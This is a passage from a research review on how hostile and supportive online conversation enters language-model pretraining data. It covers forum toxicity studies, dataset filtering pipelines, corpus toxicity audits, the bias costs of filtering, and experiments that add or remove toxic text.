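| Extremely toxic reply (above 0.8) | 2.4% |

Measured per conversation, thanks and toxicity were about equally common. This is a less positive result than the comment-level rates, but the two kinds of figure are not comparable, because a conversation with 50 polite replies and one rude one counts as having a toxic reply. The detectors are also crude. The thanks detector matches phrases such as "thank you", which can be sarcastic, and the compliment detector looks for strongly positive sentences containing "you", so it misses "Great job!"

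Bao's team compared these measures with people's judgments of which conversations were prosocial, meaning beneficial to others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, links to educational sites scored 0.62, compliments 0.54 and thanks 0.32. The share of replies that were not toxic scored 0.34, so the absence of toxicity explains only part of what people consider prosocial. Average politeness (0.03) and supportiveness (0.05) had no significant relationship with the judgments.

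This suggests that much of the goodwill on Reddit is practical help, which the EPITOME empathy scale does not count. General Reddit threads would give a model plenty of examples of such help, but fewer of explicit sympathy like "This must be terrifying", which is probably concentrated in support forums. Forums like r/depression, where users very rarely break the rules, could train a model to answer distressed posts in such settings gently.

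### Agreement with offensive comments

Warmth and hostility can also occur in the same reply, when one person sympathises with another's insult. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Just Say No* with ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They took threads from across Reddit and from ten subreddits with many offensive threads, choosing half at random and half because a classifier judged the last comment offensive. Five crowd workers per thread marked which comments were offensive towards a person or group, and whether each reply agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the comments before it.

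People agreed with 41.6% of offensive comments and 12.9% of safe ones. Baheti's team counted a reply as agreeing if at least two of the five workers labeled it that way. The workers often disagreed about stance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when the team ran automatic classifiers over 5 million threads from a six-month period, they again found about three times as much agreement with offensive comments as with safe ones.

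Their explanation is that Redditors who dislike an offensive comment tend not to engage with it, so the replies come mostly from those who share the sentiment. If so, the 41.6% is a poor measure of how many readers approved. A text predictor can't correct for this because it learns from the replies people wrote, where insults often get approval.

Baheti's team then had two models continue the same threads. DialoGPT was a small chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, after its developers had filtered out threads containing offensive phrases. GPT-3 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the team's prompt described the text as a conversation between several people on Reddit. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, a weaker form of the pattern found in people. They were also offensive less often than people were, with 179 offensive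 replies out of 2,000 from DialoGPT and 389 from GPT-3.

Removing threads with bad words from DialoGPT's training data changed its vocabulary more than its behaviour. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of the Reddit users'. DialoGPT's other offensive replies were personal attacks in clean language, or agreement with someone else's attack.

Facebook pretrained a third chatbot, Blender, on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 polite conversations meant to teach personality, knowledge and empathy. Human judges compared its replies with DialoGPT's in 250 offensive threads. They found 13.6% of Blender's replies offensive, against 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment more often, 26.0% of the time against 21.2% for DialoGPT, because it had learned to support the person it was talking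 to, whatever that person had just said. Baheti's team noticed that it often opened with "I know right?" In one thread, where two users were cursing a man called Blake, Blender called him "a real piece of work" and said it hoped he would get what was coming to him.

Fine-tuning DialoGPT on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral worked somewhat better, reducing agreement to 17.2% and offensive replies to 18.4%.

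None of these older models had modern preference training, so their failures don't indicate how a current assistant behaves by default. But they still demonstrate that models trained on public threads reproduced the social habit of siding with the insulter, which nobody had set out to teach them.

### What the public record leaves out

The text on a forum leaves out what people chose not to post and what was later removed. Moderators do some of the removing, and how much they remove differs greatly between sites. On CNN.com, Cheng's team report that moderators deleted 79% of flagged posts and 21% of the rest. Flagged posts were 3.5% of everything posted, so they would be only about 1% of the posts left for a later crawler to collect. On the large subreddits that Park and colleagues studied, moderators removed only one rule-breaking comment in ten in 2020. Restoring all the removed violations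 would raise their share of comments from 4.3% to about 4.8%.

Moderation also changes the kind of hostility that remains. Park's team found that moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and vulgar or misogynistic slurs. Inflammatory political claims are close to trolling, so a corpus collected after moderation may have lost a larger share of its bigotry than of its provocation.

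Kim and colleagues found that likes on Facebook comments increased with toxicity up to a score of about 0.53 and then fell, so the most popular comments were fairly inflammatory but seldom obscene. Avalle and colleagues likewise found no platform where likes kept rising once a comment passed the toxic threshold of 0.6. Likes and other votes affect a model only if the site hides unpopular comments or a dataset builder selects by score. Such filtering would reduce open abuse in the training data and might favour a sharp put-down over a dull, civil answer.

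Selection also happens before anyone posts, when people decide whether to comment. Kim's team compared 6.5 million Facebook comments on news stories with comments that a representative sample of 2,200 Americans were asked to write about some of the same stories. The average toxicity score was 0.330 for the Facebook comments and 0.186 for the requested ones, making the Facebook average 77% higher. People may be more polite in a survey than on Facebook, which would exaggerate the gap. But even if only half the gap is real, a model trained on comment sections learns from people who are angrier than the public, or from people at their angriest.

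Quarrels may also be over-represented because of their length. Two people who keep talking past each other can produce dozens of comments, but someone who sees that an argument is pointless and leaves adds nothing to the record. If this is right, the training data would contain many examples of people persisting in a pointless argument and very few of people dropping one. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the related evidence is mixed.

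Avalle's team found that longer threads were more toxic on almost every platform, so toxic threads carry more weight in a count of comments than in a count of threads. On Reddit, the targets of toxic replies answered nearly half of them. In the Facebook data, stories with toxic top comments also attracted more comments.

In the experiment by Kim's team, however, seeing toxic comments made people no more willing to comment, so the busy, hostile threads on Facebook may simply be the ones about divisive stories. Avalle's team found that toxicity stayed about level throughout a thread, and that participation declined in much the same way in toxic threads as in others. Friendly exchanges can also be long. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the length of the longest exchange between two people was one of the best indicators that a conversation was prosocial, with a score of 0.62. Long threads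 therefore give a model extra examples of both sustained help and sustained bickering, and no study has measured which takes up more of the text.

Private conversation is almost entirely missing from the public web. A friend who sees the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack" may call or send a direct message, leaving only strangers' replies in the public thread. People are cruel in private too, so this omission does not prove that the web makes people look worse than they are. But a model therefore learns how people comfort each other mainly from public messages.

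## Corpus audits: which conversation survives into training data

A public thread passes through several programs before a model trains on it, and most of them keep or drop the whole page. In the earlier example, one stranger answers an anxious forum post with concern and another jokes about the "live update". Few of the programs distinguish between these replies, so both usually survive or disappear together. Developers' choices have a much larger effect on how much conversation survives than on which of the two kinds of reply does.

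### One thread through the pipeline

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots begun in 2007. Its crawler copies what is on the page that day, so it collects empathetic and trolling replies alike unless a moderator has already deleted them. Some developers then remove pages whose owners object through robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Switzerland, applied the objections in force in January 2025 to older crawls. Reddit has barred nearly all crawlers this way since mid-2024, so a rule like this would probably remove its old threads too, whatever their tone.

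Next, software extracts the text from the page's code. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*) used trafilatura to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset. Trafilatura keeps the main text, drops menus and other clutter, and has a setting that leaves out reader comments. That setting removes everything people wrote below a news article, but forum posts are the main text and should mostly survive. Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) chose a different tool because it ran eight times faster and did about as well on benchmarks. Neither team reports how many comments its tool dropped, so the effect on the two replies is a guess.

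The next filters are blocklists and simple rules. C4, an older dataset from Google, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. One commenter's swearing can therefore exclude a whole page of sympathetic replies, while the live-update joke passes because none of its words is on the list. C4 also deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, which would remove quick replies like "hugs" and "lol" from a thread. Penedo and colleagues tested the punctuation rule and rejected it because it removed about 30% of all tokens.

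FineWeb has milder rules. It drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. In tests, the three rules together removed about 22% of tokens. Both example replies are longer than 30 characters and end in punctuation, so they count equally in the page's favour. Threads made up of one-line thanks, jokes and insults are more likely to be dropped than threads of long answers. This conclusion rests on the rules, because nobody has published counts by tone.

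FineWeb's deduplication software looks for pages that are at least 75% similar and keeps one of them, but it processes each of 96 snapshots separately, so a thread that stays online for years can enter the dataset many times. Penedo's team first tried removing copies across all snapshots at once. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest data, and the remaining data was worse than the deleted data, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Comparing whole pages doesn't remove an insult or condolence repeated across a hundred different threads. The Allen Institute also removes repeated paragraphs from its Dolma dataset, which could catch both.

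*OLMo* (2024) lists the steps behind the first version of Dolma as language filtering, quality filtering, content filtering, deduplication, mixing and tokenization. Content filtering is the only step designed to remove hostile text. According to Penedo's team, Dolma used rules and classifiers to detect toxicity. Such classifiers should catch a death threat but would probably miss the live-update joke.

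### What quality filters do to conversation

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters do, and researchers have measured their effect on forums. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats. Three of the formats contain most of what people write informally to or about each other. Comment sections include discussion forums such as Reddit, because the language model that labelled the pages could not reliably separate the two. Q&A forums are sites with an explicit question-and-answer layout, such as Quora and Stack Exchange. Personal blogs are individuals' accounts of their experiences and opinions. The other 21 formats include product pages, news articles, tutorials, fiction, legal notices and spam.

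A large Llama model labelled sample pages, and small classifiers learned to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the format classifier agreed with it 92% of the time. Wettig's team then labelled 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, after basic cleaning and deduplication, and applied two popular quality filters to the text.

| Share of tokens | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
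|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter halved comment sections' share of the text, while the DCLM filter raised it by half. Each filter kept only about 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens, however, so even the DCLM filter discarded most comment text. The shares imply that it kept about 22% of the text in comment sections and nearly half of that in Q&A forums, while the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 8% and 22%, respectively.

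FineWeb-Edu is the educational part of FineWeb. To make it, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Threads that comfort an anxious stranger would probably score low, as would threads that mock one, because both teach little school-level knowledge.

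To check coverage, Penedo's team trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured how well each predicted text from various sources. The FineWeb model was better at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan, Gab and the "manosphere", a group of sites known for hostility to women. The educational filter thus reduced coverage of both ordinary conversation and some of the web's most abusive conversation.

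Li and colleagues trained the DCLM filter, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text and half were a random sample of web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues describe the good examples as mostly GPT-4 conversations. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that look most like them.

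This probably favours a particular tone. GPT-4 had already gone through preference training when it wrote those conversations, so its answers reflect what OpenAI's raters liked. A filter that selects web pages similar to those conversations brings some of that preference into pretraining, before the new model's developers collect any ratings of their own. Patient explanations and polite offers of help should score well, and a long, fluent, condescending explanation could also pass easily. A page of short insults should score badly, but so might a page of short, heartfelt condolences, because neither looks much like an assistant's answer.

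No published measurement tests this directly. Li's team chose the filter because models trained on its output did better on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and none of the results they report for it concern tone. There is indirect evidence, however, that the filter selects on more than format. Wettig's team copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each topic and format. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's. Much of the DCLM filter's effect must therefore come from preferring some comment threads to others, which it can do only on the basis of their wording.

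The filters also change the mix of topics. The cleaned crawl has 1.6 tokens about politics for every token about family, friends and relationships. The ratio rises to 2.8 after the DCLM filter and 6.5 after FineWeb-Edu. These figures cover all formats, but if the same pattern holds within comment sections, both filters shift the balance from personal conversations, where people might comfort each other, toward political ones, where hostility is more common. This is plausible because topic and format were nearly independent before filtering, but nobody has checked it after filtering. FineWeb-Edu also more than doubled the share of text about health, which includes mental health, but an educational filter probably selects articles about anxiety over messages comforting someone who has it.

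In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues divided their web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They could make politics more or less common by changing the weights, but comment sections had no separate weight. Wettig's team calculated weights for formats such as comment sections, to find the mix that would most improve two benchmarks. The best mix had three and a half times the original share of Q&A forums and about three-quarters of the original share of comment sections. A developer who follows such weights ends up with more answers to questions and less open-ended talk, without having considered tone.

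### How much hostile text remains

Researchers have audited several training corpora for toxic or harmful text, with different definitions and units.

| Corpus | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WebText, used for GPT-2 | Documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 | 4.3% |
| Open replica of WebText | Documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Common Crawl | Pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic | 4.1% |
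| C4 | Pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic | 3.9% |
| Sample of Dolma 3, used for Olmo 3 | Tokens in documents that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harm | 5.5% |

The WebText audit is the oldest. OpenAI built WebText in 2019 from about 8 million pages linked in Reddit posts with a net score of at least 3. It therefore contains mostly pages that Reddit users liked to share rather than their own conversations. Gehman and colleagues found WebText twice as toxic as its open replica, even though OpenAI had blocked links from some offensive forums. They don't explain the difference.

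Gehman's team also traced where the links came from. At least 212,000 documents in the replica, or 3%, had been shared on communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (hid from ordinary browsing). GPT-2's own training data included at least 40,000 pages shared on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned r/WhiteRights. Many of these pages may have been ordinary news stories, so the counts are better evidence of careless sourcing than of hostile text. But pages shared on such forums were substantially more toxic on average. The team also found high levels of toxicity in the books that OpenAI had used to train GPT-1.

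Luccioni (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found that explicit and abusive text also remained in Common Crawl after filtering.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three corpora, Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It labelled each page as safe, toxic or "topical", which means discussing a harmful subject without promoting it. The toxic label covers five kinds of harm, and hostility is a small part of it. Sexual content accounted for more than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl. Hate and violence made up only 0.2% of all pages in Common Crawl and 0.3% in C4 and FineWeb.

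The cleaned corpora showed no reduction in hate and violence compared with the raw crawl. They had slightly more, but the difference is close to rounding error. Mendu and colleagues note that Common Crawl contains many shopping pages, which quality filters remove. This leaves a larger share of news, opinion and argument. Pages that discuss hate or violence without promoting it made up 1.2% of Common Crawl and 3.5% of FineWeb.

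Mendu's team attribute the lower overall toxicity of C4 and FineWeb to keyword filtering. This explanation fits C4, which has about half Common Crawl's share of toxic text, better than FineWeb, which is nearly as toxic as Common Crawl. Penedo's description of FineWeb's pipeline also includes a blocklist of adult web addresses but not C4's list of obscene words.

GPT-4o's labels are imperfect, especially for hostility. On 491 pages that two experts had also labelled, it found 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and 73% of the pages it put in that category belonged there. Many of its errors were on news reports of hateful incidents. The paper's examples of toxic text include a Reddit thread, close to trolling, whose address begins with "genuine question" and then asks, with an expletive, why conservatives are so bad. Mendu's team classed it as ideological harm, so the figure for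 hate and violence probably leaves out a good deal of political bait.

The highest figure in the table, 5.5%, comes from the most recent corpus, Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used an existing classifier to score every document in a 500-billion-token subset from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents that scored 3 or more contained 27.6 billion tokens. The scale covers many kinds of harm, and the count includes the harmless words in harmful documents, so the figure doesn't show that newer corpora are more hostile.

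The absolute amount is more informative than the share. If the sample is typical, the full mix of 5.9 trillion tokens has about 325 billion tokens in harmful documents. GPT-2's entire training corpus was 40 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens, so a small share of a modern corpus is more than enough for a model to learn a style from.

None of these audits reports the share of hostile replies, the figure that matters most for predicting forum text. A page-level filter will usually classify a page with 49 friendly comments and one cruel one as safe, and keep all 50. A toxic page may also contain several people objecting to the abuse. Comment-level rates from Reddit and other platforms are still the better guide to the mix of replies within threads in a model's training data, as long as the filters do not keep calm threads at a very different rate from angry ones.

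### What developers have chosen and disclosed

Some earlier developers sought out conversation for their training data. Half of the pretraining data for LaMDA, Google's 2022 dialogue model, came from dialogues on public forums. Half of the tokens for PaLM, a general-purpose Google model from the same year, came from social media conversations in many languages. Comment sections and Q&A forums together make up about 9% of the cleaned crawl that Wettig's team measured. The categories aren't identical, but conversation was clearly a much larger share of the training data for LaMDA and PaLM than it is of ordinary web data.

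Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data, according to its 2023 report on the model. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally removing demographic groups from the data by filtering too aggressively. Meta classified about 0.2% of documents as toxic. It scored each document by averaging the scores of its lines, so a single vicious reply in a long, polite thread would barely raise the document's score.

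The most open of the recent developers have handled toxic training data differently. *Apertus* reports that its developers filtered toxic content out of 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), released in October, keeps the same multilingual toxicity filters for text. Its developers also apply new opt-outs retroactively, so if a site's owner objects this year, they remove earlier copies of the page too. For image and audio data, they rely mostly on the original publishers' filtering. Olmo 3's developers released their data, so Minder's team could find and count the remaining harmful documents.

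Many leading developers disclose much less. In 2024, Penedo's team wrote that the pretraining datasets for Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral were not public and that very little was known about how the companies had made them. Li and colleagues found only coarse descriptions, if any, of the training data for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Google's first report on Gemini, both from 2023, gave no breakdown of the training data by source.

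None of the audits described here covers the data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their developers may filter out more conversation than FineWeb does, or license forum archives and include far more of it. Outsiders can't tell which from a model's polite default style, because post-training could produce that style from either kind of data.

### What filtering costs

Removing hostile text also removes text by and about people who are often the targets of hostility. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering by Perspective score could reduce the amount of writing by African American authors, because the tool overestimates the toxicity of their dialect. A year later, in the audit *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4's word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6%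 of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, and many of these were neither sexual nor offensive.

Like Perspective, a word list doesn't account for context, so it deletes a word whether friends use it affectionately or someone uses it as an insult. The model therefore loses examples of warmth as well as abuse, and it loses more warmth from some groups than from others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues found that the harm carries over to models. After several kinds of detoxification, the models became worse at predicting African American English and text that mentioned minorities.

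Dropping the word list, as FineWeb's developers did, avoids the crudest version of this problem, but quality filters can bring part of it back. In the comparison by Penedo's team, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted tweets in African American English less well than the model trained on FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu's filter has no list of forbidden words, but it selects pages for educational value, and few tweets resemble educational text. FineWeb also keeps only pages that a language classifier labels as English with at least 65% confidence, which could exclude some pages that mix languages or use a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training data.

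Mendu's team propose separating discussion of a harmful subject from promotion of it. On support forums, people who comfort someone in a crisis often mention suicide, self-harm or abuse, so a filter that removes text containing those words would delete some of the most explicit sympathy on the web. Under the three-way scheme, such threads should count as topical and stay in the training data.

The scheme works less well in practice. When GPT-4o labeled a page toxic because of self-harm, the experts agreed only 59% of the time, though this figure rests on just 12 pages that they considered toxic. The smaller model that Mendu's team trained for filtering scored 88% on self-harm, but the team tested it against GPT-4o's labels, including the wrong ones. For hate and violence, it found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had flagged. The team worked only in English and did not test either classifier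 on dialects. The scheme may protect support threads from deletion, but there is no evidence yet that it treats African American English more fairly.

### Forum text that models wrote

Newer crawls also contain AI-generated replies. In a 2024 study, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun and colleagues ran a detector over posts from three sites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share flagged as AI-generated rose from about 2% to 39% on Quora, and from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. Detector errors alone can't easily explain so large an increase on Quora. Q&A forums seem to have changed much more than discussion forums.

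The date of a crawl therefore affects how much a model learns its manners from chatbots rather than people. The collection that Li's team filtered stops before 2023, so nearly all of it predates the public's use of ChatGPT, while FineWeb includes snapshots from 2024. A filter that gives high scores to text resembling GPT-4's answers would probably also score a chatbot's reply on Quora above a person's, making the surviving conversation more uniform and more polite than what people write to each other. No audit has yet measured how much of the kind language in a recent corpus was written by models.

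## Pretraining experiments: removing, labelling or adding hostile text

Researchers pretrain similar models on different versions of a corpus and compare the results, because counting the hostile pages doesn't show what a model learns from them. Each run is expensive, so the models are small. The largest model pretrained in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1, the base model in several earlier examples, has 405 billion.

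*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that models pretrained without toxic text wrote less of it, but were also worse at recognising it and at answering questions on most subjects. The dispute over whether to keep toxic text starts from this trade-off. The team pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes books, forums and research papers. To test the effect of toxic text, they dropped every document whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold, from 0.95 (a light filter) to 0.3 (a severe one). Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples of offensive language before each recognition test did not make up for what the filter had removed.

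Quality filters, by contrast, improved the models' performance on most tasks but also made them write more toxic text, even though the filters shrank the corpus. This may be partly because documents with high toxicity scores tended to have better quality scores than the rest. Books, for example, were among the best-written and most toxic text in the Pile.

### Adding 4chan text

Longpre's team did not turn their models into assistants, so they couldn't tell whether a toxicity filter still helps after post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the Li team that built the DCLM filter) suspected that filtering might do harm. They hypothesized that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else.

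The argument rests on geometry. A network appears to represent many features of a text, such as its language or its rudeness, as directions in the space of its activations. It has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions must overlap. Li's team define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

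Here v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

They first tried this on a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. In practice, features that were common in the training data had an entanglement of about 0.8. A rare feature had a higher value, which fell towards 0.8 as the team added more examples of it.

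For example, suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the model's activations one unit away from toxicity would then also move them 0.8 units away from informality, so the model would lose friendly slang along with insults.

For the main experiment, Li's team pretrained Olmo-1B, an earlier and much smaller relative of Olmo 3, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Every model saw the same C4 text, so a loss of clean data can't explain any harm. The team raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained each mixture twice. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8%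 with 20%.

They then tested whether toxicity was represented more clearly, using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. Each probe was trained to distinguish toxic from harmless texts using the activations of one attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads on which probes were very accurate, which matters because steering acts only on the best heads. However, probe accuracy measures how easily toxicity can be detected, not how much its representation overlaps with those of other features. The claim that 4chan text reduced this overlap, or entanglement, in Olmo-1B is therefore an inference from the toy network.

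The more important test was whether toxicity became easier to suppress. Li's team tried a prompt asking for respectful output, steering (pushing the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes), SFT and DPO. The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, and Perspective scored the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives the average loss on ordinary web text (higher means worse prediction).

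| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The difference after SFT was under two points, which could be chance with two training runs per mixture. The difference after DPO was much larger, and it was larger still on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where the clean model scored 29.67 and the 4chan model 13.02.

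Under the idealised formula for preference training, a model that starts out more hostile should stay more hostile, not become less so as it did here. If the result holds up, a clearer representation of toxicity may help training on some prompts carry over to others, an effect the formula does not include.

The 4chan model's toxicity score of 2.63 under strong steering is the least useful result, because the steering also damaged the model. Its loss rose to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25 compared with 14 before steering, so it was choosing among nearly twice as many plausible tokens at each step. Text from a model this damaged may score as harmless because it has little content. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model had lower toxicity (16.25 against 19.82) and lower loss (2.65 against 2.88). On *RealToxicityPrompts*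 the comparison is less clear, since the clean model was less toxic (13.33 against 20.09) but had the higher loss.

Adding more 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below that of the clean model. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest with 15%. Li's team describe 25% as exaggerated and recommend that developers experiment to find the right amount for their own models.

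### Hostility or forum style

4chan differs from C4 in more than its toxicity. Its posts are short and informal, and people answer each other, whereas much of C4 is articles and other pages written for a general reader. Li's team did not train a comparison model on the same amount of civil forum text. Some of the benefit could therefore come from learning how people converse, or from more varied data, rather than from the abuse.

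The added text may also have been less toxic than Li's team assumed when they treated 4chan as almost completely toxic. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, sampled 100,000 pairs of posts and replies from the same collection, which covers 4chan's politics board, and found a mean Perspective score of only 0.19. Perspective misses implicit hate, so the true level is probably higher. Still, by Perspective, which Li's team also used to measure their results, much of the added text was ordinary chatter.

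A study of Twitter shows how much such a control can matter. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four assistant models, continued their pretraining on tweets, and then gave them a short round of instruction tuning. The "junk" tweets were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets were over 100 tokens long and had none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. The team then gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes situations and asks what to do. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, out of 100:

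| Trait | No tweets | Control tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

Training on the control tweets alone accounts for about half of the rise in psychopathy. Without that comparison, Xing's team would have attributed the whole rise to popular, short posts. The other half seems to depend on the kind of tweet, but psychopathy did not rise steadily with the share of junk. A model trained on an even mix of junk and control tweets scored 29.4, lower than one trained only on control tweets.

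Xing's team also defined junk by content, using GPT-4o-mini to pick out tweets with superficial topics or an attention-seeking style. Training on these tweets also raised the model's psychopathy score (46.1, against 25.8 for the controls), but it made the model more agreeable (82.0 against 70.6). Neither version selected tweets for hostility, so the study doesn't show that trolling makes a model antisocial. The most-liked comments on Facebook are moderately inflammatory, and popular tweets may be too, but the length of the tweets could matter just as much. When the team varied length and popularity separately, length had the larger effect on whether the model complied with harmful requests, but they did not report the separate effects on personality.

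The damage was hard to reverse. Xing's team increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, so that it contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17 points worse than the original on harmful requests, and did about as badly on science questions that require reasoning. Because the experiment continued training a finished assistant, the result is most relevant to developers who update an existing model with fresh social media text. In a first pretraining run, tweets would be a small part of a much larger mixture.

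### Removing and rewriting hostile text

The best-controlled evidence for removal comes from very small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Although much of the corpus is speech and writing for children, classifiers labelled 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The team checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with most of the labels.

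Researchers trained one model on the original corpus, one on the corpus without its toxic sentences, and one on the corpus without an equal number of harmless sentences. Removing toxic sentences clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes and slightly reduced its language ability. Removing harmless sentences reduced language ability by the same amount but had a smaller effect on the preference for stereotypes. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing toxicity, not just from shrinking the corpus. Li's experiment had no equivalent control.

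Trhlik and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic sentences to be harmless without changing their meaning. This slightly improved language ability but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewrites may have introduced the larger model's style and biases.

Their models resemble BERT, an older type of network that fills in missing words and doesn't hold conversations. The bias tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences or words. A weaker preference for stereotypes is an improvement, but it is little evidence of how often a chatbot would mock someone.

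Rewriting conversations could preserve what people know and how they talk while removing the abuse. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite their 4chan pairs, which lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. Conversations that Gemini made up had a similar score (0.14). The rewritten posts were as varied as the originals and less repetitive than the made-up conversations.

To check that the rewrites kept useful information, the team wrote 5,000 quiz questions about facts in the original posts. A small Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewrites answered 92% correctly, better than before fine-tuning. It also sounded more human. When asked to spot machine-written replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 31% of the fine-tuned model's replies, compared with 4% before fine-tuning. These results show that a model can learn facts and a casual style from detoxified forum posts. But the quiz didn't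 test the model's hostility, and the team didn't train a model on the raw posts for comparison.

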